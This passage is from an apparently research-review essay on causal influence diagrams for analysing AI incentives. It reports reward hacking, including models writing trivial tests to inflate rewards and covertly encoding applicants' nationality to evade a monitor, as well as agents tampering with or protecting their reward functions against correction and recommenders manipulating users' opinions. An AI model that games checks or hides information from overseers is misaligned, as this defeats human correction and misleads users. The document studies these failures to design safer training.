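An agent may also influence a variable that does not affect its reward. If we changed the invented numbers so that everybody clicked on polarising posts with probability 0.6, whatever their opinions, the recommender would still show polarising posts, and the share of polarised users would still rise from 10 to 60 per cent. Holding opinions fixed would then leave expected clicks at 0.6, so there would be no control incentive on opinions, but the users would be no better off.

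This gap is part of what Christiano had in mind when he objected in 2021 that the framework missed too many incentives. Carey's reply in his thesis is the impact incentive. It compares the value X_π that a variable takes under a policy π with the value X_π′ that it takes under some baseline policy π′, such as always showing balanced posts. Given a measure of distance δ and a threshold c, the impact incentive is present if every optimal policy π has

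E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c.

An impact incentive on X is possible if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. X doesn't have to lie on a path to utility, so the criterion covers polarisation in the changed example. But it rules out very little. If a recommender's posts affect clicks at all, the criterion admits an impact incentive on everything else the posts affect, including the user's mood, bedtime and phone battery. An analyst has to choose a baseline and a distance to say which of these effects matter.

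Carey credits Christiano with an example in which the choice between a control incentive and an impact incentive depends on how one draws the agent. A Q-learner estimates the reward it can expect from each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest estimate. One can draw it as an agent that maximises reward. Its action affects the next state, which affects the reward, so there can be a control incentive on the next state. One can also draw only the part that picks the action, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so no path to utility runs through the next state, and the criterion allows an impact incentive but not a control incentive.

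Both diagrams describe the same system, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as closely optimized for its objective. Carey concedes that this sensitivity to modelling choices is a problem and that more research is needed. Impact incentives still identify the next state as a variable to check, but they don't show, as the first diagram did, that the system as a whole benefits from shaping its future.

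### Armstrong and Gorman's counterexamples

The absence of a control incentive can also be misleading when a system has learned the wrong explanation of its own success. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection to Carey and colleagues' proposal to reward the recommender for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had not changed. In the diagram, this reward cuts influenced opinions off from utility, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on them.

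Armstrong and Gorman tested the idea on a mobile game whose operator wants players to buy expensive items. One patented method matches a new player against a skilled opponent who carries such an item, so that the new player loses and blames the loss on not having it. The variable to protect is the player's ranking of the items. The system's objective is to maximise what the player would spend if that ranking had stayed as it was before the match.

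The remedy works in the first case. A player initially knows that a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword are equally good. After losing to an opponent with the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys it. Under the changed objective, the system must predict purchases from the original ranking of the swords. By that ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword whoever the opponent was, so the system gains nothing from the manipulative match.

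They then replaced the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A mace is just as good as a longsword but takes different skills, so an opponent with a mace changes two things at once. The player overrates maces, and also starts to learn how to use one. The system only ever sees two kinds of player:

| Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| How to use a sword | Unchanged | Longsword, at the lower price |
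| How to use a mace | Mace overrated | Mace, at the higher price |

To follow the changed objective, the system has to predict what someone would buy if they knew how to use a mace but their ranking had not changed. Nobody like that appears in the data, so the data fit both the explanation that purchases follow the ranking and the explanation that they follow knowledge. If the system has learned that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts a longsword, and the remedy works. If it has learned that they follow knowledge, it predicts a mace and continues to arrange manipulative matches.

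More data may not help much. The missing combination might come from a few unusual players, such as an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on what that artist did.

The original diagram obscured the problem because its single arrow from the choice of opponent to spending stands for every effect not drawn separately, including what the player learns. Once knowledge has its own node, it lies on a path from the decision to utility, and the criterion admits a control incentive on it. The counterexample therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but a designer who had protected only the ranking would still have been wrong to think the system was safe.

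In reply, the concept's inventors agreed that the agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They wrote that the concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and they had added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought "side effect" understated the danger, because when two variables carry information about each other, an agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the protected one. The inventors granted that there might be "interesting subtleties" here.

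Another reader of the post gave an example in which the remedy still helps. Suppose a site suggests five posts in turn, and a visitor who ignores a suggestion leaves. Visitors click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks and five cat posts bring about 0.97, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. A system that predicts clicks from the visitor's original opinions estimates only about 0.66 for pandas, so it shows cats. It no longer gives up early clicks to change visitors' opinions. But the diagram still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions, and if every post on the site changes opinions, they will change whatever the system's objective.

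### Presence and strength

The criteria give the same result for a strong incentive and a negligible one. In the invented example, suppose that polarising posts leave only 15 per cent of users polarised instead of 60. These posts now bring 0.5025 expected clicks per user, compared with 0.50 for balanced posts, so the optimal recommender still shows them and the control incentive remains. But the effect on opinions now contributes only 0.0175 clicks per user, a tenth of the 0.175 it contributed before. If the share falls below one in seven, balanced posts become the better choice and the incentive disappears, although the arrows in the diagram are still the same.

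The definition also leaves out the direction of the incentive, because it depends only on whether two averages differ. If polarising posts attracted more clicks in themselves but put users in a bad mood that made them click less, an optimal recommender might show those posts despite the bad mood. The formula would still give it a control incentive on mood, even though a better mood would bring it more clicks.

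Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the arrows allow it. He suggests that a proof might resemble a known result about d-separation, which is that variables are dependent in almost all models if the graph allows them to be. Such a proof looks doubtful for value of information and response incentives. The recommender's best choice was the same for every user by a wide margin, so small changes to the probabilities would not make original opinions worth knowing. The prospects are better for control incentives, which require only that two averages differ, because exact equality would usually be a coincidence.

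Measuring the strength of an incentive requires quantities that the diagram leaves out, some of which are hard to obtain. The 0.485 figure describes users who see polarising posts but hold the opinions that balanced posts would have given them, and no user is ever in both situations. The figure can be calculated because of the model's assumption that no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks. If excitable people were easier to polarise and quicker to click, observed click rates would give the wrong answer. Carey notes that response, control and impact incentives are all defined by comparing what happens in two incompatible situations, and suggests that measuring them will require either extra assumptions or new definitions.

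He also says that the criteria are worth using when people know what affects what but not by how much. An analyst who knows less than that cannot draw the diagram, and one with abundant experimental data can calculate the harm directly without it. Everitt and colleagues argue that this partial knowledge is common in AI design, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices.

### More than one decision

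Most systems that people worry about act repeatedly. If analysts treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, they cannot tell which action an incentive belongs to. They can instead study one decision and hold the rest fixed, but this is unrealistic if the agent would adapt its other decisions too.

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens when both dials are set to 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has a control incentive on the second. If it sets the first dial to 8, no setting of the second can open the lock, so it has no such incentive. Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of each incentive, according to whether it must hold for every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, every policy, or at least one policy.

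For response, control and impact incentives, he proves that the single-decision criteria remain sound in all four versions. An analyst can turn every decision except one into a chance node and apply the ordinary test. If the test rules the incentive out, none of the four versions can occur at that decision. He does not prove that the criteria are complete for the versions that concern optimal policies. The test might therefore admit an incentive that an agent acting optimally throughout could not have, and a better criterion might rule it out.

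More is known about value of information. In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues proved a complete criterion for diagrams with "sufficient recall", in which the agent may forget earlier observations and decisions only if they no longer help it choose well. No complete criterion exists for agents that forget useful things, such as a program whose two modules pursue a common goal without seeing each other's choices. Carey shows that for a certain class of these diagrams, observations that existing tests cannot rule out can be valuable.

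When there are several agents, the single-agent criteria may admit incentives that could never arise, because a strategic rival will not behave in every way that a chance node could. The criteria may also miss incentives, because a rival who can foresee an agent's policy may react to it along paths that the arrows do not show. Everitt, Fox and colleagues observe that extra information can even hurt an agent, since an adversary who knows the agent has it may behave more cautiously.

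## How can one tell whether a diagram fits the real system?

An analyst can apply the graphical criteria correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the diagram doesn't match the system. Observing the system and checking that it does what the diagram predicts can fail to catch such mistakes, as an example in the appendix of Carey's thesis shows.

### Two diagrams for the same behaviour

An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and a second variable W always equals D. In the first diagram, the agent's utility is U = W + D, and both W and D have arrows to U. In the second, the utility is U = 2D, and W has no arrow to U. In both, choosing 1 gives a utility of 2 and choosing 0 gives 0, so the two diagrams predict the same outcomes under every policy, including policies that randomise.

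Only the first diagram gives the agent a control incentive on W. If the agent chooses 1 but W takes the value it would have had under choice 0, the utility falls to 0 + 1 = 1 in the first diagram and stays at 2 in the second.

For a recommender, D = 1 could mean that it shows polarising posts, W = 1 that the reader becomes polarised, and U the number of clicks. Suppose that whenever the recommender shows polarising posts, its designers see a polarised reader and two clicks. The posts may have caused both clicks directly, or the polarisation may have caused one of them. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can experiments that change only the posts, because W changes whenever D does. The designers have to change W separately. For instance, they could warn some readers beforehand so that the posts don't polarise them, provided that the warning does not affect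 clicks in any other way.

Carey's other example has a reversed arrow. A fair coin decides Y, W copies Y, and the utility is again W + D. An agent that could fix Y at 1 would also raise W, increasing its expected utility from 1.5 to 2. If the coin instead decided W and Y copied it, every observed frequency would be the same, but the agent would gain nothing by controlling Y.

Both wrong diagrams count as causal under an older definition that Heckerman and Shachter used in decision analysis in the 1990s. A diagram that meets this definition can be good enough for choosing the best decision and still give the wrong answer about incentives.

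### A definition of an agent

An analyst also has to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues observe in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume the answer, and they propose finding it by experiment instead. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, even if it is exactly the right size, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

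For machines, the result depends on whether one includes the process that made them. If somebody rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Most reinforcement learning systems are similar because their policies stop changing after training, so in general the agent is the training process, not the policy it produced. An auditor who experimented only on the finished system might find no agent, even though training had shaped its behaviour towards a goal.

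### Mechanism nodes

To represent a world that works differently, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each ordinary variable. The mechanism is the rule by which that variable depends on its parents. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese on one side. It tries to go left or right, but may slip on the ice and end up on the opposite side.

| Ordinary variable | Its mechanism node |
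|---|---|
| The mouse's choice, left or right (D) | The mouse's policy |
| The mouse's position after the move (X) | How slippery the ice is |
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese (U) | How likely the cheese is to be on each side |

At first the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three times in four, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew this would go left. It would also go left if the ice stayed the same but the cheese were usually on the left. So the mechanism nodes for the ice and the cheese both have arrows to the mouse's policy.

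The mouse can adapt only if it learns of the change. To intervene on a mechanism, researchers could put the mouse on the same squares many times, make the same change to the ice in every round, and wait until its behaviour settled. Pushing the mouse to the right in a single later round would be an intervention on the ordinary variable X, and the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

### Finding decisions and utilities

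The procedure has four steps:

1. For every pair of variables, including the mechanism nodes, the experimenters fix all the others, vary the first and see whether the second responds. If it does, they draw an arrow.
2. They then look for "terminal" arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything else, and stops responding when V no longer affects anything.
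3. For each terminal arrow, they mark V as a decision and W as a utility.
4. They assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

If the experimenters made the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stood, it would stop adapting to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the policy is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means of getting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the policy is terminal, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that could be removed. The mouse would ignore the cheese's location if its choice did not affect its own position. The procedure thus classifies D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance node.

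### A recommender that fits two descriptions

Researchers can also use the procedure as a thought experiment, as Kenton and colleagues did with the remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 for the content recommender. The remedy rewards the recommender for clicks predicted from users' original opinions, and its diagram rules out a control incentive on influenced opinions.

But the diagram does not show where the click predictor came from. Companies commonly build it from records of past users, whose opinions may have changed as they read the posts, before they clicked. If people reacted to posts differently, the records would be different, and so would the predictor and the posts the recommender learned to show. The mechanism for influenced opinions therefore has an arrow to the mechanism for predicted clicks, which has an arrow to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues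 conclude that the recommender may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although the ordinary diagram has no path for it.

Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a predictor whose output does not depend on how posts change people. Without that dependence, the first of these arrows would be missing and their conclusion would be correct. The same ordinary diagram fits both systems. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, write that this ambiguity casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis.

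They suggest that analysts trust the criteria only if only decisions have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms. To check this, an analyst would have to ask whether somebody fitted each part of the system to data, and how that part would have turned out with different data.

### What the experiments require

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but the proof needs strong assumptions. The experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way they like, and every agent must be able to find out about each such change and respond optimally to it. Researchers could come close to this with a simulated mouse, but not with a news app, because nobody can freely choose how readers' opinions respond to articles.

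Finding a decision node is easier than recovering the whole diagram. It requires only that some possible change would alter the agent's best policy, and that the agent's policy can respond to that change. But without stronger assumptions, the procedure may also mislabel other nodes as decisions.

One of the procedure's assumptions fails when a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, a case that matters for safety. The procedure then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this in later work.

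The number of experiments is another obstacle. In a comment on his post about the paper, Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows that fast, but the basic procedure may also have to try every setting of the other variables for each pair. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and up to 256 settings of the other eight variables for each pair. Faster methods exist for some kinds of graph. But if the system adapts only through training, each experiment on its policy may require retraining it.

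*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's summary for the public, describes the results as "an extra layer of assurance that a modelling mistake hasn't been made". Developers who can run the experiments would get that assurance. Those who only imagine the experiments may still notice a mistake, as with the click predictor, but their answers will depend on the same beliefs they used to draw the diagram.

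### Which variables are mechanisms?

Carey raised a more basic objection in a comment on the post. To apply the definition to a physical system, one must first decide which of its variables are mechanisms, and he doubted that this question has an objectively right answer. He asked, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it in practice.

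Everitt replied that a system that faces the same situation repeatedly divides naturally into ordinary variables, which take a new value in each round, and mechanisms, which are the rules behind them. He thought a reflex results from a decision by evolution, since humans would have a different one if they had evolved in a different world. This answers Carey's question, but the agent is then evolution, and an engineer learns little about the particular system being studied.

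*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving "agent" undefined. Its models follow Dawid's approach and specify which interventions are allowed. Its agents are outside the system, meaning that no variable in the system can change their behaviour. Such a model could not include the arrow from the cheese to the mouse's policy, which Kenton's test depends on.

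The problem with mechanisms also arises in the mouse example. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a diagram of the mouse's situation can include mechanism nodes or leave them out, and that the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and the later one describes the earlier algorithm as theoretical and not something people can apply in practice.

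Their alternative, which needs no mechanism nodes, measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of skill, than by guessing at random. In their version of the example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

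MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a grid of 40 squares where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. In one version, any of three squares counted as the goal. An optimal agent scored 16.8 when they measured it against the reward it was maximising, but 33.6 when they used a neural network to look for a goal that fitted its behaviour better. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its movements better than the true one.

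An analyst who only watches an agent can therefore be wrong about the utility node as well as the arrows. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change.

### Language models

There is little sign that anyone has applied Kenton's procedure to a language model. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness only in the grid world. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, because every deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

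Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to recognise as agents partly because an experimenter can describe a change in the world to them and see whether they adapt. The same test is easy to run on a language model, but the experimenter's instructions often supply the model's goal as well.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses this problem for models that deceive. Its experiments provide evidence of a causal mechanism behind the deception, but the same behaviour is compatible with an objective that comes entirely from outside the model. According to the paper, no known experiment settles whether the objective is the model's own. The answer affects the diagram's utility node, which can change with every user if the goal comes from the instructions but would stay the same if the goal is the model's own.

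### Choosing the variables

The procedure also cannot choose the variables. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton et al. qualified their original abstract to say that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the correctness of the readings.

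Kenton and colleagues find all three models reasonable. But if they are, a utility node may be only the last variable the modeller thought to include. If a model of the recommender left out clicks, polarised opinions could appear to be the recommender's goal, when they are a means of getting clicks.

They advise choosing variables and mechanisms that people know how to measure and set. A variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should exclude a value of another by definition. The level of detail matters too. Kenton expected that merging variables would not hide the presence of an agent, though it could change the number of agents and which nodes are decisions, but he had no results on this in 2022. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) has since studied how coarse models with mechanism nodes relate to more detailed ones.

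People and machines may not share variables. In the 2023 discussion about the sprinkler and the violet cube, Everitt first answered that a variable comes with a way to measure it and a way to set it. Once these are fixed, he argued, everyone who runs the same experiment will find the same causal relationships. The gardener and the sensor measured "violet" differently, so they had different variables. The commenter replied that agreement about variables isn't guaranteed unless something like the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. That hypothesis, which the commenter attributed to the researcher John Wentworth, says that different kinds of mind will arrive at much the same concepts.

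Everitt points out that natural language has the same problem, which is a good defence of using diagrams to describe AI systems. The defence is weaker when designers use a diagram to rule out an incentive, because they rule it out only for the variable as they measure it. If they measure readers' opinions with a questionnaire, the news app might still gain clicks by changing something the questionnaire misses.

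### Missing arrows

When the criteria rule out an incentive, they do so because certain arrows are missing from the diagram. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. The original recommender diagram has six of the ten arrows that its five nodes could have between them, so it relies on four such assumptions. One is that users' original opinions affect their clicks only through the posts they see and the opinions they end up with. This would be false if people who had just changed their minds clicked more, perhaps to reassure themselves.

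Drawing too many arrows is usually safer than drawing too few. If an arrow represents no real effect, the criteria may admit an incentive that does not exist, and the analyst loses some time checking it. If a real effect has no arrow, the criteria may rule out an incentive that does exist, as in Carey's example when the arrow from W to U is missing.

Information links are an exception, because wrongly adding one can hide an incentive. The system that recommends a calorie intake sees only the user's step count. If an analyst wrongly drew a link from the user's actual activity to the recommendation, the step count would look useless, and the analyst would conclude that the system had no incentive to respond to the step count.

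Experimenters can look for a missing arrow by changing one variable while holding the others fixed, but only between variables that somebody thought to include. Suppose engineers test how well an AI agent can break into computers on a simulated network that they believe is sealed. In their diagram, the agent's commands affect the simulated machines, which affect its score. The diagram has no path from the commands to any real company's machines, so the criteria rule out control and impact incentives on those machines.

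If somebody has left a connection to the internet open, the agent's commands can reach real machines, and it may attack them to get a higher score. The engineers' reasoning would be valid for the network they meant to build. They could easily check the missing arrow by trying to reach an outside address from inside the network before they start the agent. They are more likely to think of this if the diagram includes the real machines as a node, because the missing arrow is then a claim they can test.

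## Has a diagram led to a safer way of training or running a system?

A diagram can help engineers decide what to check before they start an agent, but it would be more useful if it led them to a better objective, training method or prompt. Researchers have published several attempts at this, ranging from arguments about ideal agents to tests on language models. For each attempt, we can ask whether the method works and how much the diagram contributed to it.

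### Reward tampering

A reinforcement learning agent usually gets its reward from a computer program, which its designers may correct when they notice mistakes. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the agent can change the program too. They write the reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t the program's settings at that time.

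In the main example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the program. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its total reward sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

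In the diagram, the agent's first action A1 can affect the next reward R2 in two ways:

- A1 → S2 → R2. The agent changes the world, for example by moving a diamond.
- A1 → Θ2 → R2. The agent changes how the program scores the world.

Designers want to keep the first path and cut the second. They can do this by making the agent score its plans with the program as it stands when the agent makes them, a method called current-reward-function optimisation. At time k, the agent then maximises

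Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_t).

The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because those settings are already in place when it acts at time k. It can still change later settings, but the higher scores they would give do not count toward its current plan.

This leaves a longer path, A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3, because the agent will choose its next action to suit whatever reward function is in force by then. An agent that takes this into account when planning has a reason to protect its current reward function. On the grid, it walks around the user to avoid correction and gathers rocks, so the fix for one kind of tampering has led to another.

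Designers can also cut the longer path by making the agent plan as if its current reward function would govern all its future actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the squares that change the reward. On the grid, it gets corrected along the way and gathers diamonds.

One drawback is that the agent does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Another is that it ignores the possibility of correction, so it may carry rocks to the goal area and later have to clear them away to make room for diamonds. It also optimises for a future that will not happen, which may restrict how designers can train it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may already plan this way, which would fit the earlier simulations, in which Q-learning left its off-switch alone.

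Other designs let the agent prepare for corrections. It can treat the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward, or predict what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy. Such an agent has reason to learn more about what people want, but it might do so by interrogating them. It may also ignore a genuine correction if it wrongly judges it uninformative.

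An agent can also tamper with the information that reaches the program instead of the program itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations, so that the program can withhold reward from an agent that has interfered with its camera. The paper proves that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in the proof rewards only that policy, and designers who knew the policy could program it directly. Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world.

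People had found most of these remedies without the diagrams. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed current-reward-function optimisation, which scores plans by the current reward function, and Everitt and colleagues think he may have been the first to do so. Everitt and colleagues' contribution was to work out when each remedy succeeds. For example, current-reward-function optimisation requires that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. If other agents could inspect the reward function and would cooperate only with agents whose goals they liked, the agent could gain by rewriting it. The diagram would show this effect as an arrow from Θ2 to a later state. Everitt and colleagues think such assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

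All these results concern what a perfectly optimising agent would have reason to do. The paper leaves it to later work to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test them.

### Path-specific objectives

Designers can cut paths through other variables too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to specify what values it should take and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political opinions are delicate because designers may think it wrong to rank them, or may not trust their own ranking. A share price can be delicate because the law may forbid a trading program from pushing it in a chosen direction. A reward function is also delicate because an agent that rewrites it can remove the penalty for doing so.

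A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for utility that it gains through a delicate variable. The designers choose a default action ā. They then score each possible action a by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under the default:

score(a) = E[𝒰(a, Z_ā)].

In the recommender example with invented numbers, if the default is balanced posts, 10 per cent of users end up polarised. With opinions held at that level, polarising posts score 0.485 and balanced posts score 0.50, so the recommender now chooses balanced posts. The operator gets about a quarter fewer clicks than the 0.66 per user that an ordinary click-maximiser would have brought.

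The choice of default, or a small error in the estimates, can undo this result. If the recommender already shows polarising posts and its designers take this as the default, they would hold users' opinions fixed at 60 per cent polarised. Polarising posts would then score 0.66 against 0.50, and the recommender would keep showing them. Under the original default, if the designers believed that moderate users click on polarising posts with probability 0.47 instead of 0.45, those posts would score 0.503 and the recommender would choose them.

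The objective doesn't make an agent ignore the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers score its actions with the person's position held fixed on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the agent uses the short way. (It doesn't help the person out, since nothing in its reward asks for that.)

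They then tested the objective in a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and small neural networks learn to recommend articles that users will click on. Users who click visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Under ordinary scoring, the networks gradually attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

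The experimenters treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the system may legitimately try to win. They changed only the score that decides which networks to copy, and calculated it with preferences that the network had not influenced. They obtained these preferences in three ways:

- They kept the preferences that users had at the start.
- They simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations.
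- They assumed that each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.

The experiment used 100 random seeds, with 2,000 steps per run. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The version that simulated random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary training, as intended. Training took less than 15 per cent longer.

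Preferences still drifted, even when the system recommended articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, whether or not it has an incentive to change their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the objective is safe only if the delicate variable is also "stable", meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless somebody deliberately tries to influence it. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They connect this with Armstrong and Gorman's objection that an agent may systematically influence a variable without having an incentive to.

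To calculate the objective, designers need a causal graph, measurements of the delicate variable, and a forecast of how it would have developed under the default. The experimenters had all of these because they knew the simulation's rules. The operators of a real news app would have to measure readers' opinions and predict how those opinions would have changed if the same readers had seen other articles.

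When effects extend over several steps, even unlimited experiments on real users would not be enough to measure the right quantity. Suppose today's posts affect whether a user comes back tomorrow. Coming back leads to more clicks, which the objective should count, and also to changes of opinion, which it should ignore. Experimenters would need to observe a user who has come back but who holds the opinions the same user would have had after the default posts. Nobody can observe both courses of events in one person, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions about how the two are related.

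The diagram contributed more here than it did to the remedies for reward tampering. Stating a path-specific objective requires saying which causal paths to cut, and the proof that the objective removes the control incentive uses the graphical criterion. The general idea predates the diagram work, since Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that an agent might maximise a quantity while ignoring its influence through some channel, mostly for single decisions. The 2022 paper extends this to many steps and shows that several earlier proposals are special cases, including current-reward-function optimisation, which treats the reward function as the delicate variable and holds it at its present value.

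### MONA

Both of these methods require designers to say which variable to protect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead removes the agent's incentive to influence anything that happens after its current step. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up an undeserved reward in a later one.

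Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and with the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later on:

| Training method | What the agent's action at step i earns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T |
| MONA | r_i + approval_i |

The overseer has to give this approval without seeing the outcome. An agent can therefore still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose purpose the overseer understands.

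The paper uses causal influence diagrams only in one short subsection and a proof of a few lines. In the diagram of ordinary training, paths run from an action through later states to later rewards. In MONA's diagram, the later rewards are not utility nodes for the present action, so the criterion rules out a control incentive on them and on the later states. The paper also claims in its theorem that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of these variables, but the criterion shows only that such incentives are possible. MONA's diagram does show a remaining incentive, since the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present step.

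The MONA paper introduces the diagram after the method, to formalise an explanation already given in words. It traces the aim of training on approval to a 2014 proposal by Christiano, who later doubted that the diagrams could assure safety. The method is connected to earlier work on diagrams. Farquhar was also the first author of the paper on path-specific objectives, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the 2021 remedy for the content recommender as a special case of MONA. But they do not claim that a diagram led them to the method.

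They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set with the same answer for every test, and then programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The researchers trained ten models with each method. To leave room for improvement, they had first told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this affected what it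 tried during training.

In the second setting, the same type of model had to rewrite a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A model could therefore score higher by hinting at nationality in ways the monitor didn't detect.

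The models trained in the ordinary way did so through the tone of the summary. In one example, the model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. To confirm that nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary models then performed much worse, while the MONA models performed the same as before. The MONA models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. Both kinds of model almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties, which were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

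The monitor did not cause the ordinary models to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality covertly. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before training.

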